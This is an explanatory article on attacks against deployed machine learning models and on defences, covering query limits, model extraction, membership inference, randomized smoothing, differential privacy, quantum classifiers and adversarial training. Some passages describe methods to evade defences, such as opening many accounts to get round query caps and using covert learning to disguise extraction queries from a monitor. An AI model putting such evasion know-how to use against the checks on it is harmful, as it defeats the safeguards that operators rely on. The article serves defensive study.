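# Limiting what attackers can reach in deployed machine learning systems, alongside defences built in during training

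## Two places to defend a model, and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to withstand them. A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program tunes these on examples until most of the function's answers are right. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004 and the discovery of an effective way to attack neural networks to 2013. Attackers have since learned to copy models as well as fool them, and to extract facts about the examples used to train them.

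Suppose a company trains a neural network to recognise road signs and offers it over the internet. Customers upload photographs, and the service returns a label, such as "stop", with a confidence score, such as 97%. The company worries that somebody will get the network to read a stop sign as a speed limit. Its engineers could alter photographs to cause this mistake, attach the correct labels, and train the network on them until it withstands such alterations. This is called adversarial training. It is a training-time defence, because the protection is in the network's parameters and nothing is added when the model runs. The company could instead leave the network alone and change the service around it, by refusing odd files, removing the confidence score, or limiting each customer to a hundred photographs a day. These measures reduce the model's deployment-time exposure, which is everything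 about the running model that an attacker can query, observe, share or alter.

### Six questions about exposure

An operator can describe exposure by answering six questions, each with a type of control that narrows the answer.

| Question | In the road-sign service | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the service accept? | Any image file, or only live frames from a camera | Input checks |
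| What does it return? | A label, a label with a score, or an explanation as well | Coarser outputs |
| How many queries does it allow? | A hundred a day, or as many as the customer pays for | Query limits |
| Which internals are visible, and to whom? | A parameter file that four engineers can open, or forty | Access control |
| Who shares the hardware? | Nobody, or another customer's program on the same processor | Isolation |
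| What may the output trigger? | A line in a log, or a car's brakes | Separation of authority |

Input checks come from ordinary software security, and Google lists them among its controls for AI systems as a way to block or restrict adversarial queries. How much they help depends on what the attacker could otherwise send. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access examination of deployed systems with millions of users. They observed that someone who can upload a file can replace every pixel, whereas someone who has to fool a camera needs a printed patch, a specially made object or a projector, all of which take more effort. The physical attacks also tended to work in some video frames and fail in others, which a defender can treat as a warning sign. Deciding which inputs are invalid is the hard part, because a real stop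 sign and a poster of one both make good photographs, and the large public datasets of the time gave them the same label.

Some outputs give an attacker far more information than others. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, the extra output with which a service shows why it gave an answer. One form of explanation is the input gradient, a list of how much the score would move if each pixel changed slightly. For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, so a single query reveals them all. In one experiment that the survey covers, researchers copied a network for handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they received only labels. A cap of 100 queries a day would stretch the label-only attack to ten days but would not delay the gradient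 attack. Operators therefore have to set output detail and query limits together.

Query limits slow an attack down. *Input threats*, practitioner guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions. At one a minute, this takes about 167 hours, or a week in which somebody might notice. But Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 hours at the same rate. They also warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits. It may be more useful to monitor queries for failed attacks. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the model and the software, and proposed that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This requires stateful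 detection, in which the operator keeps a record of past queries and looks for sequences that resemble an attack.

Access control covers both the model's interface and the files behind it. RAND lists restricting the interface to authorised users as a security control against model theft and other threats. The files need at least as much care, because an attacker who has the parameters can calculate the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from many of the model's answers. Isolation protects against another user on the same machine, who may pick up leaks between customers or side-channel signals such as timing and power draw without querying the model.

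Separation of authority limits the damage an attacker can do by fooling a model, though it does not make the model harder to fool. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models downstream acted on it. If authority is separated, a car's sign reader may report "speed limit 100", but another component, with a map and its own rules, decides whether the car speeds up.

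### Attacks, access and adaptation

Evasion means changing an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. In a well-known case, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier misread them. The change can be too small for a person to notice, but it doesn't have to be.

In model extraction, an attacker rebuilds a model, exactly or approximately, from its answers to queries. A competitor of the road-sign company might submit fifty thousand street photographs and train its own network, called a surrogate model, on the photographs and the returned labels. The competitor can then sell the surrogate, or study it without querying the original again and look for alterations that fool both models.

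Membership inference means finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models usually make smaller errors on training examples than on new ones, so a simple version of the attack checks whether the model's error on a record falls below a threshold. Learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis if the model was trained on patients with a rare disease, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, though membership may be harmless to reveal when the data are photographs of road signs.

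How feasible these attacks are depends on the attacker's access. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), a black-box attacker has an access token for the service, as any customer does, and gets only answers to queries. A grey-box attacker also knows some details, such as the network's architecture or part of the training data. A former employee who remembers the design would be one. A white-box attacker can see the whole model, as somebody with a copy of the parameter file can.

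Researchers use these terms loosely. Oksuz and colleagues found "black-box" applied both to services that return only a label and to services that return the full gradient, which differ by a factor of a hundred in the digit experiment. They propose stating separately what the attacker knows about the model and what the interface returns. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), a study of image classifiers, adds that much of the black-box literature also assumes the attacker knows the architecture, which an ordinary customer may not know.

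An attacker may also know about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the designer uses that knowledge to adjust the attack. Suppose the road-sign company slightly blurs every upload before classifying it, which removes fine-grained tampering. This stops an attacker who doesn't know about the blur, but one who does can apply the same blur to trial images while searching and keep only the alterations that survive. A defence tested only against the first attacker may therefore look excellent but give little protection. Evtimov and colleagues point out more generally that a good benchmark score reflects performance against an attacker whose capabilities never change. Attackers can also adapt to controls in the service. Someone who learns of the daily cap can open fifty accounts and submit 5,000 photographs a day. OWASP accordingly recommends capping total use across all accounts as well as use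 by each account.

### Fixed parameters and adjustable services

A deployed model's parameters don't change until the developer retrains it. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) therefore treats them as frozen and looks for defences in the serving system, where an operator can throttle traffic, filter content or block an account. An operator can lower a query limit within the hour, and the limit works the same way for any model.

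Retraining is slow for reasons beyond the computing it requires. Evtimov and colleagues describe systems in which later code relied on a model's outputs following a particular distribution, and in which engineers had to run old versions beside new ones until the new version had processed enough data. As a result, weaknesses in the models often persisted for long periods. The team found it more practical to keep the model unchanged and surround it with defence algorithms that engineers could patch quickly. They based this recommendation on experience inside one organisation and did not test it with a comparison.

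Service-side defences can also be slow to improve. In Lee's design for a hypothetical language-model provider, a fast loop acts on individual accounts, such as by blocking a known abuser, within milliseconds to a day. Getting better at recognising abusers takes much longer, because the slow loop adjusts thresholds and retrains the detector over weeks or a quarter.

A company that posts its model's parameters for download cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can run the model privately without query limits, withheld scores or logging. Oksuz and colleagues note that per-query controls no longer apply to explanation models once they are published, and the same reasoning holds for published weights. OWASP makes a similar exception for its limits on access, volume and output detail, which no longer serve their purpose if the attacker can use the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere. The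 company keeps only the controls inside its own product, such as a camera-only input or a separate component that operates the brakes. A defence built in during training, however, is part of the parameters, so everyone who runs an unmodified copy has it, including attackers, who can study it for as long as they like.

### Models on quantum hardware

Some researchers train classifiers that run partly on quantum computers, and the same six questions apply to them. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, while a qubit has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the original state. Gates are operations that change the state before measurement, and some link qubits so that their measurement results depend on each other.

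A parameterized quantum circuit is a sequence of gates, some with adjustable angles. *SoK* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a survey that includes its own experiments, describes how such a circuit is usually trained. The quantum processor runs the circuit, an ordinary computer compares the measured output with the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the angles to reduce the error, much as it would the weights of a neural network.

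An image has to enter the circuit as a quantum state. Angle encoding turns each feature into a rotation of its own qubit, so a value x takes a qubit from |0⟩ to cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩. An image of 28 by 28 pixels would need 784 qubits, so researchers generally shrink it first. Amplitude encoding writes all the pixel values, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, into the amplitudes of a joint state. Since n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, ten are enough for the same image, but preparing the state is more complicated and suffers more from hardware noise.

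The classifier's output is an average of repeated measurements. For each qubit, the program counts a measured 0 as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, and the average estimates the expected value, which lies between −1 and 1. Each run and measurement of the circuit, called a shot, gives one sample. With N shots, the statistical error of the average is at most about 1/√N, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 shots. Each query to a quantum model is a batch of shots, so the answer varies a little between queries even when the input stays the same.

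Hardly any developers own quantum hardware, so they send their circuits to cloud services such as IBM Quantum, Amazon Braket and Microsoft Azure Quantum. The provider's software translates each circuit into operations the machine can carry out, so an insider at the provider may see the model's design. Nowmi and colleagues class a cloud provider that can see translated circuits as a grey-box attacker. When two customers' circuits run on one chip, operations on one set of qubits can also disturb nearby qubits, an effect called crosstalk.

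Quantum classifiers are still small and mostly experimental, so attacks on them are for now mainly evidence about prototypes. Nowmi and colleagues call the field "nascent", and their best classifier reached 92.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, a score that classical networks passed in the 1990s.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A security proof holds only under its assumptions, which for models are often narrow. For example, a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change how a model labels a stop sign does not cover an attacker who uses a large sticker. Evtimov and colleagues argued that most attackers who matter in practice are of this sort, because nothing requires them to keep their changes small. Vassilev and colleagues add that the widely used learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs that cryptographers have for some of their methods, so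 the evidence for most defences comes from tests.

In a laboratory test, the experimenter chooses the attacker's access, and this choice can bias the result in either direction. White-box access shows the worst case and may overstate what a paying customer could do. A weak or non-adaptive attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) criticises evaluating learning-based security systems only in the laboratory, because this overstates their practical impact. Many of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed also changed the attack method when they changed the information available to the attacker, which makes it hard to tell how much the extra information contributed.

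Incident records come from real services, but they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Surveys can uncover a little more. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and gave what it described as the first estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered. It concluded that such incidents were less common than ordinary security breaches, though practitioners can report only the attacks they detected. According to Lee, providers keep their abuse data private because publishing it would reveal how much abuse got through, create legal exposure, and show attackers what the detectors catch.

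In a simulation, Lee trained a detector on artificial user sessions and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, which only a simulation can supply, but 0.313 against the delayed and incomplete labels that a real trust-and-safety team would have. An operator with only the second set of labels would have concluded that a nearly perfect detector was a poor one. The size of the gap depends on how Lee built the artificial data.

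## What proofs say about training guarantees and query limits

### A certified radius against evasion

Adversarial training has no guarantee. When it works, engineers know that the attacks they tried found no harmful alteration, but another attack might succeed. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee for a different method.

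In the road-sign service, randomized smoothing would work as follows. The engineers train the network on photographs with random noise added, so that it learns to read noisy signs. The noise is Gaussian, which means that it shifts each pixel by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When a customer uploads a photograph, the service makes many copies, adds fresh noise to each, and returns the label that the network chooses most often. Suppose the network would answer "stop" for a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up, "speed limit", for a share pB. Then no alteration smaller than R can change the most common label, where

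R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of an alteration is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues identified the network that is easiest to fool among all those that answer "stop" on 90% of the noisy copies. With two labels, it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's alteration. An alteration of size s lowers its share of "stop" answers from 90% to Φ(1.28 − s/σ), which reaches 50% when s is 0.64. Any other network with the same starting share keeps at least as large a share after the alteration, so the result holds for every architecture.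 R is also the largest radius that can be certified from the shares alone, because for any larger alteration there is some network with the same shares whose majority answer changes.

A radius of 0.64 is small. It covers changing one pixel by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by 16 levels each. A sticker that alters 2,500 pixels by half the full range makes a change of size √2,500 × 0.5 = 25, about forty times the radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

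Accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. Cohen and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. At a radius of 0.5, their classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, and it labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly. At a radius of 3.0, the figures for the best classifier were 12% and 44%.

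The guarantee also takes computing time, because the service cannot compute pA exactly and has to estimate it. The team used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate, which took 110 seconds per image and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then declined to answer on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can provoke such refusals with an alteration slightly smaller than R. Smoothing is only partly a training-time defence, because the service adds the noise and takes the vote while it runs, so someone who downloads the parameters and runs the network once per photograph has no certificate.

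The theorem also does not cover the other attacks. A competitor can collect the smoothed service's answers and train a surrogate on them. The theorem does not limit what an attacker can infer about the training data either, so protection against membership inference needs a separate guarantee.

### Privacy fixed in training and privacy spent on answers

*Privacy* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes this guarantee, differential privacy, as the condition that an attacker cannot distinguish a model trained on the whole dataset from one trained with any single record left out. The usual definition sets a number ε and requires that including or excluding one record change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, an attacker who begins with even odds that a patient's record was in the data can become at most 73% sure.

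A developer can obtain this guarantee during training. In the most common method, the training program limits how far one example can move the parameters in each step, then adds noise to the step. Each step adds to the privacy loss, and the program keeps a running total. The total stops growing when training ends, because everything an attacker does afterwards is a calculation on the finished parameters and does not use the records again. The bound is therefore the same after ten queries or ten million. It holds against a white-box attacker who has the parameter file, and it also covers a surrogate trained on the model's answers. If the developer later trains a new version on the same records, the two totals add up.

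An operator could instead train the model in the ordinary way and add noise to its answers. Each answer then uses the records again, so the privacy loss grows with every query. Basic composition, the simplest rule for combining losses, adds them up, so at 0.1 per query the total after 100 queries is 10. One answer can shift the probabilities by a factor of up to e^0.1, or about 1.1, but 100 answers can shift them by up to e^10, or about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee. A sharper rule brings the total down to about 5.9, still a factor of about 350, if the operator accepts a further 1-in-100,000 chance that the bound fails. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less.

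Operators who add noise to a model's answers must set a total limit in advance and stop answering when they reach it. The limit must cover all accounts together, since customers can pool what they learn. Private training needs no such limit, though its noise usually reduces accuracy. It protects only the training records, so a customer can still fool or copy the model.

### Copying a linear model

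Most proofs about extraction favour the attacker. A lender's model might multiply each of 100 facts about an applicant by its own weight, add up the results and a constant, and turn the sum s into a confidence score p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Anyone who sees p can recover s as ln(p/(1 − p)), so a score of 97% means s is about 3.5. Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in 101 unknowns, which are the 100 weights and the constant. After 101 suitably different queries, the attacker can solve for all of them exactly.

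In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) carried out this attack on Amazon's machine learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. One model classified 64-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes, so it had 10 × 65 unknown parameters. They recovered it with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

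The obvious countermeasure is to return only "accept" or "refuse". The attacker then picks one applicant whom the model accepts and one whom it refuses, and queries an invented applicant halfway between them. The answer shows which half contains the boundary, and the attacker halves the distance again. Twenty steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a million, which puts a point almost exactly on the boundary. A hundred boundary points generally determine the whole boundary, and finding them takes 100 × 20 = 2,000 queries. The copy then makes practically the same decisions as the model but does not reproduce its scores, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number changes the scores without changing any decision.

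Hiding a model's scores increases the number of queries needed to steal it but does not prevent the theft. For the linear models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, one attack that works without scores took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as with scores. Another method repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the points where the copy was least certain. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on over 99% of the tested inputs.

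The attacks need so few queries because the attacker chooses the inputs. Ozer and Yun compare learning from random points with learning from chosen ones, using a line through the centre of a circle that separates two classes of points. A learner who receives random labelled points needs on the order of 1/ε of them to place the line within ε of its true position, while one who chooses the points needs only about log(1/ε), by binary search. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly a thousand random points or ten chosen ones.

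Model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, is a case of active learning, in which the program picks the examples to be labelled. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) pointed out that any active-learning algorithm that may invent its own examples is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. For a linear classifier with d inputs, one such algorithm needs about 2d·log(1/ε) labels to produce a copy with error ε. Making the copy ten times as precise therefore takes a fixed number of extra queries rather than ten times as many.

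They also tested a service that gives a wrong answer at random with a small, constant probability. The cost of copying most linear classifiers rose from $0.09 to $3.65, or from about 900 queries to 36,500 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. Under a cap of 100 queries a day, copying would take a year instead of nine days. That might protect a model whose owner replaces it every few months, but an attacker with ten accounts would need only about five weeks, and honest customers would get wrong answers at the same rate. Making the errors depend on the query resisted the existing active-learning attacks better but did not stop an attacker who used traditional passive learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that preventing extraction might require giving up accuracy.

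Theorists have extended this work beyond linear models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives algorithms that provably reconstruct decision trees and collections of trees without error, and bounds the number of queries they need. Ozer and Yun present an attack that provably works on neural networks with one hidden layer. They explain that it cannot extend to all deeper networks, because some can compute functions whose outputs no efficient attacker can tell from random numbers. Those networks are artificial constructions, so their resistance offers little assurance about deployed models such as road-sign readers.

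A more general limit appears in *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models openly while their owners keep control over use. One theorem rules out perfect protection against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. Another limits how many answers, N, an owner can safely give out:

N < c(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error of the copies the owner wants to prevent, δ is a permitted failure probability, and c is a constant. An owner who wants to rule out even rough copies must set a larger ε and accept a lower cap. Raising ε from 5% to 10% divides the cap by about four.

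The cap is necessary, but staying below it does not make a model safe, because the bound applies to answers to random, independent inputs. For a model with a complexity of about 100 and a copy error of 10%, the bound is roughly 10,000 times c answers, but an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the scores can copy the lender's model with 101 answers.

### Repeated guesses and the attacker's time

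An attacker who wants to fool a model once may not need a copy. It may be enough to submit altered photographs until one works. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose r is one in 10,000. With 1,000 queries, the attacker succeeds about 9.5% of the time. With 100 accounts and 1,000 queries on each, the chance of success is over 99.9%. To keep it below 1%, the operator would have to limit the attacker to 100 queries across all accounts, which could be difficult without turning away ordinary customers.

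If each attempt succeeds with probability r, an attacker who makes n attempts has a chance of about r × n of succeeding at least once, as long as r × n is well below 1. In that range, a training-time defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed reduces the attacker's overall chance as much as a query limit ten times stricter, and using both reduces it a hundredfold. With r at 0.00001, at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, but with 100,000 attempts this rises to 63%, so the better-trained model also needs a limit on total attempts.

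Independence is a strong assumption. Further attempts may add almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success if they are all variations on one idea that the model withstands. If the attacker learns from each failure, r rises during the attack and the formula underestimates the risk.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, turned this probability into a condition on the attacker's time. In its general form, a model is secure against a given attack if

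t1 + t2·Q ≥ tmax,

where t1 is the time the attacker spends modifying the model, t2 is the time to make one query and check the result, and Q is the number of queries needed to succeed with a chosen probability. The developer sets tmax, the length of time that counts as long enough. One value they suggest is 20 years.

If r is again 0.0001, with no modification and ten seconds per query, an attacker needs about 30,000 queries, or three and a half days, for a 95% chance of success. To stretch this to 20 years, r would have to fall to about one in 21 million. These times are for an attacker who makes one query at a time. Using a hundred accounts in parallel would cut the three and a half days to less than an hour.

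If the provider keeps the parameters closed and offers no way to retrain the model, the attacker can only submit queries, so t1 is zero and the defence has to make Q very large. The operator can help by increasing t2, for instance by imposing a wait between queries. With open weights, the operator cannot control t2, and the attacker can retrain the model to remove a defence. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence for open weights should therefore aim to make t1 about as large as tmax, so that removing it takes about as much effort as training a model from scratch. The modification methods they considered took less than an hour on cheaply rented processors.

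The condition applies to one attack at a time. Its inputs are estimated from attacks that people have already tried, and a new attack may have a higher r or a smaller t1. Creţu and colleagues accept that nobody can currently prove such a bound for all attackers.

### Whether a monitor can recognise an extraction attack

Since attackers can get around a cap by opening more accounts, an operator may prefer to look for suspicious queries, as in stateful detection. In 2023 the cryptographer Ari Karchmer examined whether defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries could provably prevent extraction. He defined a defence as complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches clients who are trying to reverse-engineer the model and stops them in time. He proved that for models as complex as a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defence of this kind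 can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness, assuming that the problem of learning parity with noise is hard.

The problem is to find a secret string of bits by using queries. Each query is a string of the same length, and the correct answer is 1 if the two strings have 1s in common at an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. Each answer has a small probability of being wrong. If the queries are random, finding the secret seems to be very slow. A 100-bit secret has about 10³⁰ possible values, and the best known algorithm is only somewhat faster than trying them all, as Ozer and Yun explain in their notes.

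Finding the secret becomes easy if the attacker can choose the queries. To find the first bit, the attacker sends a random string and then the same string with its first bit flipped. The correct answers differ only if the first bit of the secret is 1. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, this comparison gives the right result 82% of the time, and a majority vote over 30 such pairs is almost always right. Finding all 100 bits of the secret this way takes about 6,000 queries.

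A monitor could easily notice pairs of queries that differ in one bit. Covert learning, which Karchmer and Ran Canetti introduced in 2021, is a way to disguise them. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025), which Karchmer co-wrote, explains that, by definition, an efficient program with only random examples of the function must be able to produce a record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. The observer then learns no more than random examples would reveal, while the person who sent the queries learns the function. Karchmer's extraction attacks use this disguise. The attacker can fix all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the monitor works.

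Covert learning is useful only for functions that are hard to learn from random examples. Anand and colleagues point out that if a function is easy to learn this way, the learner can query at random and has no need to disguise its queries. A monitor is in a weak position either way, because an attacker can copy an easy model with ordinary-looking queries and, for the hard models the theorem covers, can make unusual queries look ordinary.

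Karchmer's proof relies on the subexponential form of the assumption, under which even very slow algorithms fail to solve the problem if they are much faster than trying every secret. Cryptographers consider this plausible, but nobody has proved it. The theorem covers only efficient monitors that judge clients by the distribution of their queries. It does not rule out identity checks, prices or a cap on the total number of queries, and a covert attack still has to fit within the cap. The disguised queries imitate honest ones whose features vary independently of each other. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph don't vary independently, so a road-sign service might still stop these queries by rejecting anything unlike a photograph. Anand and colleagues note that researchers have made little progress in finding new covert learning algorithms. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust claims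 that a monitor is provably sound, but it does not show that monitors fail against the attacks people use today.

Anand and colleagues designed protocols for quantum hardware that hide a client's purpose from a provider without relying on a cryptographic assumption. The client wants to estimate certain properties of an unknown quantum state that the provider holds. It requests randomly chosen measurements and calculates the estimates afterwards. The distribution of the requests is almost the same whatever the client wants to estimate, so even a provider with unlimited computing power could not work out the client's aim from them. The paper does not apply these protocols to copying a commercial classifier.

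### Quantum classifiers in high dimensions

Extra qubits may make a quantum classifier easier to fool. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) reviews a 2020 result by Nana Liu and Peter Wittek that relies on the geometry of spheres. On a globe, half of the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator. On a sphere with many more dimensions, almost all of the surface lies in a thin band around any equator. The possible states of n qubits form a similar space, whose number of dimensions doubles with each added qubit. When a classifier divides this space into two large regions, nearly every state is close to the boundary.

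Liu and Wittek showed that the distance from a random n-qubit state to the nearest state with a different label shrinks in proportion to 2⁻ⁿ. Going from 10 qubits to 20 would divide that distance by about a thousand.

The theorem assumes that inputs are drawn at random from the Haar distribution, which treats all directions in the space alike. A real classifier receives encoded photographs or experimental measurements, which occupy a small and unusual part of the space. West and colleagues report a much milder result for a common form of angle encoding, where the change needed to cause a misclassification shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so going from 10 qubits to 20 would divide it by about 1.4. The choice of encoding therefore affects security. Both results concern whether a nearby misclassified input exists, and neither gives the number of queries an attacker would need to find it.

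Quantum mechanics allows certificates similar to those from randomized smoothing. The review describes work by Weber and colleagues that relies on the fact that no measurement can perfectly distinguish two overlapping quantum states. If every measurement struggles to distinguish an altered input from the original, the classifier cannot treat the two very differently. For example, suppose a classifier with two labels assigns a state to the correct one with probability 0.9, and the probability of any measurement outcome differs by at most 0.3 between the original and altered states. The correct label then keeps a probability of at least 0.6 and remains the more likely one. Weber and colleagues derived a sharper bound that is provably the best possible for two labels. Like Cohen's radius, it covers only small alterations.

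### Copying a quantum model with an ordinary computer

An attacker only needs to reproduce a quantum classifier's answers, not simulate its circuit, which may be hard. Franz Schreiber, Jens Eisert and Johannes Jakob Meyer studied when an ordinary computer can reproduce these answers, and called the resulting copy a classical surrogate. They used the fact that, with angle encoding, the expected value of the measurement is a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves in the input. The gates that encode the data determine which frequencies can occur, and the trained gates determine only how strongly each wave contributes.

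In the simplest case, the circuit encodes one input x with a single rotation gate. Its output then has the form a + b·cos(x) + c·sin(x), whatever else the circuit does. Three queries are enough to find the coefficients. Suppose the outputs at x = 0, π and π/2 are 0.7, −0.3 and 0.6. The first two equal a + b and a − b, so a is 0.2 and b is 0.5. The third equals a + c, so c is 0.4. The attacker can then calculate the output for any x without the quantum computer. This is the equation-solving attack that worked on the lender's model, with cos(x) and sin(x) in place of the applicant's details. It requires the attacker to know the encoding.

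If the circuit encodes x with L such gates, the series has up to 2L + 1 coefficients, so ten gates can require 21 queries. Designers often repeat the encoding. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (Pira and Rebentrost, 2026) describes data re-uploading, which inserts the same inputs again in successive layers so that the circuit does not need more qubits. This makes the model more expressive, but for a single input, the number of queries needed to copy it grows only in proportion to the number of repetitions.

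Having several inputs makes a much bigger difference, because their frequencies combine. With d inputs, each encoded L times, there can be (2L + 1)ᵈ coefficients. Even when L is 1, ten inputs can give 59,049 coefficients and twenty can give about 3.5 billion. A model is easy to copy if its number of frequencies grows slowly with its size, but exponential growth soon makes it impractical to solve for every coefficient. Even then, if most coefficients are close to zero, an attacker may get a good approximation from the few that matter.

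These calculations treat the outputs as exact, but the attacker sees only averages over shots. The statistical error is at most about 1/√N for N shots, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000 shots, and reducing it to 0.001 takes a million. Copying the model with 21 coefficients to an accuracy of about 0.01 would take 21 × 10,000 = 210,000 shots, and copying the model with 59,049 coefficients the same way would take about 590 million.

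An operator could try to exploit this by allowing only 100 shots per query, which leaves an error of up to 0.1. Honest users would get the same noise. Because the label depends on the sign of the expected value, it would almost always be right for an input with an expected value of 0.5, but close to random for one with an expected value of 0.02. An attacker who wanted more precision could repeat each query a hundred times and average the answers, which again takes 10,000 shots.

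## Laboratory attacks on defences built into training

Unlike randomized smoothing, most defences built into training have no proof of robustness, so researchers test them with attacks. Many published defences failed as soon as someone who understood them designed an attack. Adversarial training has held up better, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and protects only against the kind of alteration used in training.

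### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small after an attacker has altered every example in the most harmful way. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a minimum over the parameters of a maximum over the alterations:

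min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, x is an image with the correct label y, and δ is the attacker's change to it. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over all examples. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. In the most common test ε is 8/255, so the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the range.

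Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used, one training step on an image goes as follows:

1. Add a small random alteration.
2. Calculate how the loss would change with each colour value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
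3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

Suppose a value starts at level 100 and the random alteration moves it to 103. If higher values keep raising the loss, the next two rounds take it to 105 and 107. The following round takes it to 109, and step 3 lowers it to 108.

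With the ten rounds, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also benefits from far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images made to imitate a dataset with only 50,000 training photographs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The dataset, CIFAR-10, contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after the attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for these defences, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

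Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 98 robust models on the leaderboard for this test. On average, they label 53.44% of attacked images correctly. The most robust model labels 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, so the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Differences in architecture account for part of this gap. On average, the robust models are 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture.

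When Bunzel collected the data in July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The top result comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that blocks small variations in its internal values on every query, so the result does not come from training alone. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% without such an addition.

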